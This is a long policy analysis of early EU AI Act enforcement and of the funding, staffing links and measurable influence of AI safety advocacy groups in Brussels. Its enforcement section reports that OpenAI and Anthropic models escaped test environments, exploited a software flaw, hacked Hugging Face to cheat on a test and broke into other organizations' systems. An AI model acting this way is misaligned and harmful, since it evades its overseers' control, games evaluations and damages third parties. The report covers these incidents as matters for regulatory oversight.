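The AI Office had few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people. A few days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that an additional 38 people would monitor AI companies. In September, the *New York Times* put the AI safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). These counts may cover different groups of staff, but by any of them, the unit responsible for overseeing the world's most advanced models is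 about the size of the Centre for Future Generations.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. All the providers it contacted got questions about general-purpose models, and those whose models pose systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said that only some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions because the Commission had been in close contact with the others for months.

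She said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Pour Demain and Interface had focused on evaluators' access and independence during the code process. The Commission's first questions thus covered a subject from their policy briefs, though others may have put it there.

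The AI Office sent its questions on copyright to a larger group of over 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. Many of the creators' demands had been dropped from the code, but the duty to publish this summary was in the Act itself, so the code's chairs could not weaken it.

A request for information is the Commission's mildest tool. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company for not answering, before using stronger powers.

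### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

Two incidents soon tested these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. Stan reported that they had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had broken into the systems of three other organizations during testing.

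Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relied on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A news agency report, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), had named both companies on 9 October. By late November the Commission had asked for more information. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission's questions included which parts of the EU the incidents had affected and whether, as reported, new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

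Lawyers doubted that the Act covered the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release. Read broadly, this exemption means a company has no duties under the Act when a model escapes from a laboratory, however much damage follows.

The exemption may be narrower than that. It applies to work done before a model reaches the market, so it would be harder to invoke for Sol if OpenAI was already selling the model in the EU when it escaped. Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything done during development were exempt. But no court has decided how the two provisions interact. In 2025, SaferAI's Henry Papadatos criticized the code for a related gap, the omission of models that companies use only internally.

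Axel Voss, who had supported duties for general-purpose AI since the first debates on the law, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology that changed so quickly. Two months was a short time to judge a new regulator, but his criticism came from the center-right, which had pressed hardest for lighter rules on industrial AI.

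### The letter of November 2026

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain moved from defending the dates to demanding that the Commission use its powers. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, signed their open letter to the European Council, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other researchers. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories wrote that the latest models, led by Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities. They added that AI systems had escaped human control and attacked European computer systems.

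They wanted the EU to make full use of the Act's penalties, up to removing a model from the market, and to back an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada had proposed. They argued that their measures would benefit European companies.

Their most practical request was for the capacity to verify companies' claims. Whether a model falls into the upper tier depends largely on how much computing its developer says it used. An official could roughly check that figure from the number of chips and the length of the training run. For example, at about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 10,000 leading chips of the 2023 generation would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The AI Office would need reliable chip records and staff who know how efficiently companies use the chips. Test results are harder to verify, because someone may have to run the tests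 again with access to the model.

The letter was addressed to the European Council, which brings together the heads of state and government. It can offer political support and influence the budget, but only the Commission can open a case against OpenAI. The signatories were also more certain about the facts than the Commission, which was still asking both companies where the EU had been affected.

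A month earlier, a coalition of 59 entrepreneurs, scientists and other leaders had also sent the heads of government The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), which listed "Simplification over Suffocation" first among five priorities. Its signatories wanted the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 to do more for European AI. An AI Office that could check companies' computing records would have to compete for some of the same money.

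On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

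## Funding, staff links and the criticism they draw

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU in their November 2026 letter to verify what AI companies report about themselves. Critics want similar checks on the policy research organizations. A few donors, several of whom made their money in technology, pay for much of the groups' work, and people from the same circle now advise the AI Office.

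### How to find out who pays

Readers can start with the EU Transparency Register, which has a code of conduct and lets anyone complain about a lobbyist who breaks it. They can find older entries no longer on the official site in LobbyFacts, a free database that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl run, with data back to 2012.

The Future Society's entry is unusually informative. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* shows a total budget of €1,990,992 for 2023, almost all of it from five donors:

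| Donor | Amount in 2023 | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |

These names do not always show who provided the money. The entry gives no owner for DALHAP Investments. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages accounts for other donors, who recommend where their money should go, so a grant in its name could come from any of those donors.

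Funders' databases can fill some of these gaps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications and recommends grants to wealthy donors, has one of those accounts at the Silicon Valley foundation. The fund started in 2019 with money originally from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who still funds most of its grants. It publishes every recommendation with the donor, the recipient and the amount. Its list confirms the Future of Life Institute's grant to The Future Society, but gives the amount as $365,000, not €365,000. Somebody probably copied the number without converting it.

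National registers sometimes contain more information than the EU's. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 entry in the German parliament's lobby register noted that the institute had withheld some information (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2023). Its 2026 entry names the Lightcone Foundation as a donor of about €38.5 million in unrestricted funding in 2025, and includes the institute's audited accounts (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The 2026 entry also lists zero euros in lobbying spending and zero full-time lobbying staff in Germany, although it names three people who lobby there.

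Annual reports are most useful for total budgets. The Centre for Future Generations spent €7.28 million in 2025 and took in €5.58 million, drawing the rest from reserves. Its Dutch charity filing, *Standard form publication requirement*, puts both figures about €160,000 lower. The think tank lists its funders on its website but not how much each gave.

The table combines these sources for the six groups. A matching pledge is money that a group gets only if it also raises funds elsewhere.

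| Group | Budget | Known donors and grants | Still to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $17 million spent in 2024 | Vitalik Buterin, 2021; Lightcone Foundation, €38.5 million in 2025; $640,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2019–2020 | Who funds the Lightcone Foundation; how much the institute spends on EU policy |
| The Future Society | €1.99 million in 2023 | The five donors above; through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $197,000 in 2020, $84,000 in 2022, $97,000 in 2024, $336,000 in 2025, and $319,000 plus a $150,000 matching pledge in 2026 | Donors behind the Silicon Valley foundation; owners of DALHAP |
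| SaferAI | Not in these records | Tallinn: $214,000 in 2022, $95,000 in 2024, and $200,000 plus a $111,000 matching pledge in 2025 | Total budget; any income from advising AI companies |
| Interface | Not in these records | No grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list | Total budget; main donors and amounts |
| Centre for Future Generations | €7.28 million spent in 2025, for four technologies | Dreamery, Tanka and Powoki foundations; several funders of single programs | Amount from each donor; share spent on AI |
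| Pour Demain | Not in these records | Tallinn: $70,000 in 2024 | Total budget; other donors |

SaferAI may also have received $100,000 through Manifund, a website for charitable grants. Longterm Wiki's *General support for SaferAI* lists the grant but marks the record as needing attention.

### The main donors

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a holding of shiba inu, a joke cryptocurrency, in 2021. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million. The institute raised only $85,000 in 2024 and covered the rest of its spending from its endowment, according to its *Finances* page. About half of that spending went to other organizations as grants. The institute therefore both lobbies and funds other groups, including The Future Society.

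Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute about $1.9 million in the institute's early years. Moskovitz also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and provided $277,000 of its 2026 grant to The Future Society.

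The Centre for Future Generations depends on a different group of donors. According to its *Funding principles* page, co-founder Steven Schuurman's Dreamery Foundation and the Tanka Foundation cover its basic costs for the first five years. Dreamery has also supported pro-climate and pro-European political parties. The think tank's smaller funders include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which works specifically on AI safety, and ARIA, a British government research agency. Its rules allow ARIA's funding because they exclude only "primary funding" from governments and corporations.

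Several of these donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many of its supporters believe that preventing global catastrophes, including ones that advanced AI might cause, is among the best ways to do this, because such disasters could harm everyone alive and all future generations.

### How the budgets compare

Corporate lobbying budgets are much larger. Soler (2025) reports in *Big tech, banking, energy* that the 162 companies and trade associations that spend the most on EU lobbying spent €343 million in the year to February 2025, 13% more than the year before. Meta and Microsoft were among the biggest spenders, but the list also includes banks, energy companies and chemical manufacturers. The average spend was about €2.1 million, slightly more than The Future Society's entire budget for 2023.

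Comparing the reported figures directly would be unfair to the non-profits. According to Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* page, companies report what they spend on EU lobbying, while non-commercial groups report their total worldwide budget, most of which may have nothing to do with the EU. The Future Society's four registered lobbyists together worked the equivalent of two full-time jobs on EU AI policy in 2023, including research.

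Rights groups have their own funding network. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations, has awarded €13.6 million to public interest organizations in 27 countries since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The fund's 2025 annual report reports 60 organizations and 14 fellows, so the average grant is small. The Centre for Future Generations alone spent more than half as much in 2025 as the fund has awarded since 2020, though not only on AI. Some of the rights groups' money also comes from technology fortunes. The fund's partners include the Hewlett Foundation and a part of the Omidyar Group, which eBay's founder set up.

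Many Brussels think tanks take money directly from technology companies. Friends of Europe's *List of partners in 2024* (2025) puts Google in its highest band, €250,000 to €500,000, alongside the European Commission. Five large technology companies were paying members of CEPS, one of the contractors for the code of practice. The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from large technology companies and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. The Future Society accepts company sponsorship for its Athens Roundtable, though each package is only about 1% of its budget.

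### The Politico profile

Politico published the best-known early scrutiny of this funding in late 2022, in a profile of the Future of Life Institute. According to a summary by the Armenian news site NEWS.am, Politico described the institute as a lobbying group backed by Elon Musk, with links to a controversial ideology popular with technology billionaires. Politico also named Tallinn and Buterin as donors. Musk had just bought Twitter and begun mass layoffs, and Politico suggested that his reputation could make lawmakers nervous about talking to the institute.

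Politico's profile, though critical, reported that most people thought the institute's three-person Brussels team had been effective. Kai Zenner, the adviser to Axel Voss, called the team "rather pragmatic" and praised its legal and technical knowledge, though he thought it was sometimes too worried about technology. Zenner had reason to be sympathetic, since the institute had built on an earlier proposal by Voss. Still, he was an experienced parliamentary adviser who knew who funded the team and found it useful.

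Politico overstated the institute's success when it also reported that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to the institute. The Council's text of December 2022 postponed most of the duties the institute had asked for.

### Do donors set the agenda?

The concentration of funding is the best evidence that donors could influence these organizations' positions. DALHAP provided 38% of The Future Society's budget, which the organization would have struggled to replace. Two major donors also help run the organizations they fund. Tallinn has sat on the Future of Life Institute's board since its founding, and Schuurman chairs the board of the Centre for Future Generations. The Future of Life Institute says that its donors do not influence its positions, but acknowledges Tallinn as the exception.

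A donor can have influence without giving instructions. Tallinn can choose groups that already share his concerns, and those groups can then afford to hire staff, write papers and attend meetings. He has funded all three organizations behind the letter of November 2026. He has also funded Pour Demain, SaferAI and The Future Society, which protested together in July 2025 against cuts to the code's publication duties. Officials who don't know that several organizations share a funder may think each came to the same demand separately.

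Some donors have had a financial interest in the companies the Act regulates. Tallinn led an investment round in Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The Future of Life Institute's ban on donations from AI companies does not cover people who own shares in them. But the November letter called for full enforcement of the Act, which would be a poor way to protect Anthropic if that was the donors' aim.

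According to InfluenceWatch, critics argue that the institute's proposed limits on open-source models would make it harder for start-ups to compete with large technology companies. The objection is reasonable, but even if the limits would help large companies, that does not show that anyone paid for that result.

The groups' best reply is that they have disagreed with their donors in public. In September 2023 The Future Society proposed three tiers of rules, while the Future of Life Institute, one of its largest donors that year, wanted a single category. The timing weakens the example a little, because the institute made its grant in the second half of the year, possibly after The Future Society had published its proposal. But The Future Society was still arguing for tiers in December.

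Buterin's gift is an even clearer case of a donor without control. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026) reports that he expected the institute to get $10–25 million for his tokens. The institute sold them for roughly $500 million and turned toward political advocacy. It says he has no role in its decisions. At its 2024 rate of spending, $500 million would last almost 30 years, so it has little reason to fear losing a donor and little need to persuade anyone else to fund its work.

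Musk's case supports the same conclusion. His company xAI refused to sign two of the code's three chapters, while the institute campaigned for a strict code and criticized xAI's safety policy.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the grants to The Future Society, SaferAI and Pour Demain as general support, so the groups can choose their own projects. But a group that has to apply again next year may avoid annoying its donor. To settle whether donors influence them, the groups would need to publish how much each donor gave each year, who is behind intermediary funds, and any conditions in the grant agreements. Donors would also have to disclose their investments in AI companies. Readers could then check whether a group changed its position after a grant or kept criticizing companies in which its donors held shares.

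### Do catastrophic risks crowd out rights?

Critics can point to the third draft of the code, which made discrimination an optional risk to assess but kept loss of control on the main list. They can also point to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, mostly for work on advanced AI. That is far more in one year than the European AI & Society Fund has awarded since 2020. However, very little of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money goes to EU policy, and rights groups also have other funders.

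In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a March 2026 analysis for the news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) described two traditions competing to decide which AI risks matter most: effective altruism, which emphasizes humanity's long-term wellbeing, and an approach to AI ethics based on human rights. In the article's public introduction, Bertuzzi wrote that the catastrophe-focused agenda has growing influence on how the EU implements the Act and could affect how it regulates AI companies, though enforcement had not yet begun.

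There are good reasons to doubt that one concern simply displaces the other. Pour Demain and The Future Society signed the joint letter asking the chairs to restore the disputed risks to the main list, and the chairs gave legal reasons for removing discrimination from it. Tallinn has also given $142,000 to the European Center for Not-For-Profit Law, which works on civic freedoms, and $178,000 to AI Forensics, which investigates online platforms. Both amounts are small by his standards, but the European AI & Society Fund's average grant is small too.

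The AI Office also works on issues other than catastrophes. In May 2026, just over 40 of its more than 140 staff worked in the safety unit, according to a Commission reply that Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Uuk reported that in November the office was consulting on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments, which it had prepared with the EU's rights agency. The delay to the high-risk rules hurts this work more than any think tank does, because nobody has to carry out such an assessment until December 2027.

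CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026) described the dispute as increasingly divisive. In the United States, the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for spreading fear of AI. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics of the administration call this a distraction from the public's own growing concern. The European rights groups' complaint differs from the administration's, since the administration wants less regulation altogether.

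The confidential feedback forms from the code process would help settle whether safety groups reduced the code's attention to fundamental rights. They would show whether any of the groups asked the chairs to shorten the list of risks or the chairs did so for other reasons. For the enforcement stage, the AI Office could publish how it divides its staff and evaluation contracts among cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

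### Do staff links compromise neutrality?

Bertuzzi also wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. In the public introduction to his article, he does not give a number, name anyone or say what counts as a link. The word could cover anything from working at an organization the movement funds to attending a conference as a student, and only some of these would matter for a regulator's neutrality.

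The movement's job sites openly encourage people to apply to the EU AI Office. In the summer of 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Staff member at the Safety Unit of the EU AI Office* (2026) advertised posts with a September deadline. The career advice group 80,000 Hours' *European Union, AI Office* page lists the office among places with promising roles for people who want advanced AI to go well. These pages show that supporters see the office as a good place to have influence. They don't show how many people applied or were hired, and the Commission's vacancies are public.

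Other people's career moves are easier to document, and they go in both directions:

| Person | Non-profit or research post | Public body | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Moës | The Future Society | Vice-chair of the Act's scientific panel | Non-profit |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, University of Cambridge | Chair of the scientific panel | University |
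| Mantas Mazeika | Center for AI Safety, United States | Member of the scientific panel | Non-profit; he held both posts when appointed |
| Laura Lázaro Cabrera | Center for Democracy and Technology Europe | Co-chair of the Act's Advisory Forum | Non-profit; she holds both posts |
| Jimmy Farrell | Pour Demain | Secretariat of Parliament's internal market committee | Public body |
| Risto Uuk | Future of Life Institute | Research for the Commission | Public body |
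| Mark Brakel | Future of Life Institute | Dutch diplomatic service | Public body |

The Center for AI Safety announced Mazeika's appointment itself (CAIS, 2026). None of these people moved from one of the six groups to a job in the AI Office's safety unit.

The scientific panel gives critics stronger evidence than the public part of Bertuzzi's analysis does. Its chair and vice-chair both come from organizations that have received money from Tallinn, who gave the Cambridge program $280,000 in 2024. If Moës still has ties to The Future Society, he could advise the AI Office on a case in which the group has already taken a side.

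But many leading researchers have received money from Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants to Stanford, Berkeley, Cornell and Oxford. Excluding everyone he has funded would remove many of the people who know how to test advanced models. Experts with industry experience often have more direct conflicts of interest. Three people are also a small part of a panel of 60, although the chair and vice-chair have more say than ordinary members. A rights advocate and a company executive jointly lead the Advisory Forum, a separate body.

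The AI Office has struggled to find qualified staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed low pay, slow procedures and pressure to hire people from across the member states. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the Centre for Future Generations complained that after more than 100 days the office still had no head of AI safety and no lead scientific adviser. It wanted the office to hire leading researchers, as the British institute had. The Commission later chose Matthieu Delescluse as head of AI safety, according to MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. People who believe AI could cause a catastrophe may be more willing than others to accept a lower salary, so a regulator that pays badly could unintentionally hire many of them.

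The Commission says that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This addresses doubts about their competence but not their neutrality, since a cybersecurity expert can also support effective altruism. Companies also recruit people from government, as Mistral did with Cédric O.

Article 68 of the Act requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of AI providers and to publish a declaration of interests. Readers can therefore check whether Moës has declared any continuing tie to The Future Society and whether Mazeika has declared his job. The independence requirement does not mention non-profits or their donors, so the declarations are useful only if members also list those links. For the safety unit, the Commission could publish its rules on when officials must step aside and how many staff came from companies, universities,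 government and non-profits. It could do this without naming junior officials or asking anyone about their philosophy.

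## How to judge whether a group had influence

Political scientists treat influence as a causal link between what someone wanted and what happened, so knowing who funds a group does not show whether its work changed the law. By that definition, the Future of Life Institute had no influence over any duty that France would have proposed anyway, even if the institute asked for it first. The Future Society and Interface may have influenced the rules on external evaluation even though the final code contains an exemption they did not want, because without their work companies might have got the whole requirement removed.

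*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes three methods of assessing a group's influence and recommends combining them because they err in different directions.

### Comparing requests with results

Researchers can compare what a group asked for with the final text and treat a close match as a sign of influence. This method, called preference attainment, can pick up influence exerted in ways that left no trace, such as a private phone call, and researchers can apply it to many groups at once. But a group can get what it wanted because a more powerful actor wanted the same thing, so the method tends to overstate influence. Groups may also ask for more than they expect to get, which makes the comparison less reliable.

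The result depends heavily on how the researcher counts successes. The French draft of May 2022 wholly or mostly met five of nine requests the Future of Life Institute had made that March. The Council's December text met only one outright, or five if postponed duties count as successes. A simple count also gives the request about defining a general-purpose system the same weight as the request for independent assessment, which would have cost companies far more.

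In a variant called paired comparisons, the researcher compares two actors at a time and gives a point to the one whose position was closer to the outcome. Suppose a rule's strictness runs from 0 to 10, the final rule is a 6, and without any lobbying it would have been a 4. A non-profit that asked for 10 is four points away from the result, and a company that asked for 3 is three points away. The company gets the point, although the rule moved two points in the non-profit's direction. The method therefore underrates groups with ambitious demands. It also becomes unwieldy with many actors, because *n* actors make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The six policy research organizations make 15 pairs, but the nearly 400 organizations in the code process make almost 80,000.

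This method works fairly well for the AI Act because many position papers and the main drafts are public and dated. It works less well for the code because the AI Office keeps participants' comments confidential.

### Following the documents

Process-tracing means reconstructing the steps between a group's request and the decision. Dür's main example is a 1995 study by Maria Green Cowles, who credited a group of leading industrialists with helping to bring about the Single European Act, the treaty that launched the EU's single market. She relied on the group's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. The French draft of 2022 contained ideas similar to the Future of Life Institute's, and the timing is consistent with influence, but no published document shows that the institute had access to the officials who wrote the draft.

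This method tends to understate influence because researchers can conclude that a group had no effect when they have only failed to find a document showing one. It is also less reliable when officials act on a reaction they anticipate. For example, the code's chairs may have softened a duty without any company asking, because they expected companies to refuse to sign otherwise.

For the AI Act, researchers have successive Council drafts, some minutes, and lobbying papers that governments released on request. For the code, they have the chairs' notes on the second draft. The records are thinnest for the trilogue and for the last three months of the code process, when negotiators and drafters made some of their most important choices.

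### Asking the people involved

Researchers can also ask groups, their rivals or outside experts who mattered. This is relatively easy and covers every kind of lobbying, but it measures reputation for influence. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents don't organize against it. Dür found that non-profits and business lobbyists working on EU trade policy each complained about the other's power. Similarly, Google said that other participants in drafting the code outweighed model developers, while civil society groups said that the AI Office had sidelined them.

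For the AI Act, evidence of this kind consists of scattered remarks, such as Kai Zenner's praise for the Future of Life Institute's Brussels team, and about a dozen interviews by Schyns. There is no known survey of the Act's negotiators or the code's chairs. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry could capture regulation, but they studied the United States. Researchers could do a similar study in Brussels by questioning the 13 chairs and vice-chairs separately and checking their answers against the drafts.

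### What researchers have found

Researchers have published few studies of this kind on the AI Act and even fewer on the code. Those described here mostly cover companies or broad types of organization, and none measures the influence of the six policy research organizations.

To judge influence, researchers need to know what groups wanted before they can compare it with the result. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) measured such preferences in *AI regulation in the European Union*, using 505 replies from organizations in the EU to the Commission's 2020 consultation on its white paper. On a scale from 1 to 5, businesses rated the importance of mandatory requirements at 4.18 on average, academic institutions at 4.54 and NGOs at 4.72. Businesses thus started out in favor of some binding rules, at least when the Commission asked about them in general terms. The gap between businesses and others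 was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. None of the 12 questions they analyzed concerned general-purpose models, and they did not compare the answers with the final law.

Lake (2026) made such a comparison with 326 position papers from the same consultation in *What Survives Legalisation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. Lake used fixed rules to sort sentences by theme, grouped papers with similar priorities into six clusters, and measured how closely each cluster's themes matched those of the 2020 white paper and the final Act. Between the white paper and the Act, similarity fell most for the clusters focused on industry's concerns and on innovation, and least for the cluster focused on technical governance. Companies and business associations wrote about 70% of the papers in the industry cluster.

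Lake does not conclude that industry lost the lobbying battle. A law has to specify duties and supervisors, so papers about those subjects resemble it more closely, whoever wrote them. The method also captures what a paper emphasizes better than what it recommends. The same caution applies to the Future of Life Institute's draft articles, which were bound to look somewhat like the Act because the institute wrote them as law.

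*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, uses process-tracing to explain why EU legislators resisted the large American companies until June 2023 but made major concessions by December. It covers the period from June 2022 to December 2023. Wang attributes the change to European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had better access to their own governments, more credible information, and values closer to the EU's. The timing supports this explanation. But he describes the final deal as only encouraging self-regulation for most models, when the Act imposes binding duties on all providers, with some exceptions for open-source models. He therefore overstates the concession and, with it, the start-ups' influence.

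*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of influence tactics. Birhane and colleagues defined 27 ways companies can bend regulation to their interests and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The articles covered the AI Act trilogues and three international AI summits, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurred. They looked only for capture by companies and governments, so their study cannot show whether a non-profit succeeded in influencing regulation.

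In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, written for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared all four versions of the code. They found that it made significant concessions to industry, especially in the last few months, but that external assessment remained. They also wrote that the final text no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, although it still has four that companies must always assess. If careful readers disagree about the outcome, they will also disagree about who got what they wanted. Torchio and Goodger thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions, so their paper is not fully independent evidence about those two groups.

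### A procedure for checking a claim

Readers can test a claim of influence with public documents by combining the first two methods:

1. Fix the request and its date. Use a document the group published at the time, and look for a specific demand. "Regulate AI responsibly" is too vague to test.
2. Find the first official text that contains the request. If that text is older than the request, the published request cannot have caused it, though an earlier private conversation might have.
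3. Look for earlier or independent sources, including other non-profits, researchers, companies and existing laws.
4. Check who opposed the request. Success against strong opposition is better evidence than success when nobody objected. There may be more than two sides. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists President Macron, the large technology companies and LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI, among those who tried to influence the Act.
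5. Ask what would probably have happened without the group. This is always a judgment, so it helps to write down the reasons.

The table applies these steps to five claims that a supporter of the groups might make. High confidence means that dated documents nearly settle the question. Medium confidence means that the documents favor one conclusion but leave gaps, and low confidence means that a single new document could change the conclusion.

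| Claim | Request | First official text | Other sources | Main opponents | Without the group | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future of Life Institute got general-purpose AI into the law | August 2021; draft articles in March 2022 | French draft, May 2022 | Axel Voss, ALLAI, several governments | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, some governments | Probably in the law anyway, after ChatGPT | May have helped it happen sooner, but was not essential: medium |
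| The Future Society got duties divided into tiers | September 2023 | Spanish presidency's plan, October 2023 | Stanford researchers, Bruegel | Future of Life Institute; France, Germany and Italy | Probably some kind of tiers, as a compromise | May have helped with the design, but was not decisive: medium |
| The Future Society got the compute threshold | September 2023; a figure of 10^24 in December | Late trilogue drafts, 2023 | Research paper of July 2023 | Google | Probably a threshold, since tests of capability were immature | May have promoted the method: low. Did not get its figure: high |
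| SaferAI shaped the code's risk management steps | Framework of February 2025 | First draft, November 2024 | Company policies, Seoul commitments, international standards, the chairs' own research | Companies, over the amount of detail | Much the same steps | Its framework did not shape the basic design: high. Its comments may have affected details: low |
| The groups saved the enforcement date of August 2026 | Civil society letter, July 2025 | The Act itself, July 2024 | The Commission's own interest in keeping the date | Trade associations and chief executives who wanted a pause | Probably the same date | Little direct influence, perhaps some through work on the code: medium |

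Torchio and Goodger provide further evidence on the last claim. In May 2025 a news report alleged that the Commission was considering pausing the whole Act, but it later emerged that the Commission had considered a pause only if there were problems with technical standards. This suggests that the Commission already saw the lack of standards as the main reason for delay before civil society wrote its letter in July. That reason applied mostly to the high-risk rules.

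Three sets of documents could change these verdicts: France's correspondence with outside groups in early 2022, the Spanish presidency's notes from the autumn of 2023, and SaferAI's comments on the code. National governments are worth asking, since Sweden released the trilogue papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent it.

### Common errors

Groups have good reasons to report success to their donors and supporters. When Jones reported France's backing in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, he didn't mention Voss or ALLAI, or say that the French draft left out independent assessment. Even if every statement was accurate, readers would still get an exaggerated idea of the institute's role. The quickest way to correct that impression is to compare the report with the group's original list of demands.

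Campaigners against corporate lobbying can make the opposite mistake and overstate industry's success, since doing so helps them present the problem as urgent. The day before Parliament's final vote in March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two other watchdogs said that one-sided lobbying had left general-purpose AI "largely exempted from the rules", but the text before Parliament had a chapter of duties for it. Birhane and colleagues wrote that the code "was diluted at each stage" until human rights protections became optional, but the third draft strengthened external evaluation and the final text restored some attention to rights.

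Spending can mislead in the same way. *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, a paper by von Eynern and Schnock for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, called the Digital Omnibus a lobbying success. They noted that technology companies' spending on lobbying in Brussels had risen from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, and thought the increase was probably connected to the Commission's adoption of some of the industry's demands. The Omnibus's overlap with those demands deserves investigation, but the spending total does not explain why the high-risk rules were delayed and the rules for models were not. Dür cites an American project on 98 policy issues in which a group's money only weakly predicted its success and business did only slightly better than other groups.

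Matching text can also mislead, because two documents can have a common source. The Future of Life Institute took its definition of general-purpose AI from Slovenia's draft, so similar wording in a later law could have come from either. A large number of supporters can mislead for the same reason. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research organization SOMO, describes how technology companies spread one argument about innovation through trade associations, consultancies and think tanks, which made support for it look broader than it was. The same caution applies to safety groups that share a funder or sign the same letters. An unusual figure or a copied mistake is better evidence of where a text came from than a phrase common in the field.

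Finally, many accounts of the Act give too little weight to ChatGPT. Gstrein and colleagues describe how its popularity surprised EU legislators and started a debate about whether general-purpose AI needed its own rules. A group that had been asking for such rules would have seemed more influential in 2023 even if it had stopped work the year before. But ChatGPT doesn't explain everything, because Members of Parliament were already debating general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and the French draft appeared six months before the chatbot did. Parliament's duties for foundation models came after ChatGPT's release, so any group that claims credit for them has to show why the publicity alone would not have produced them.
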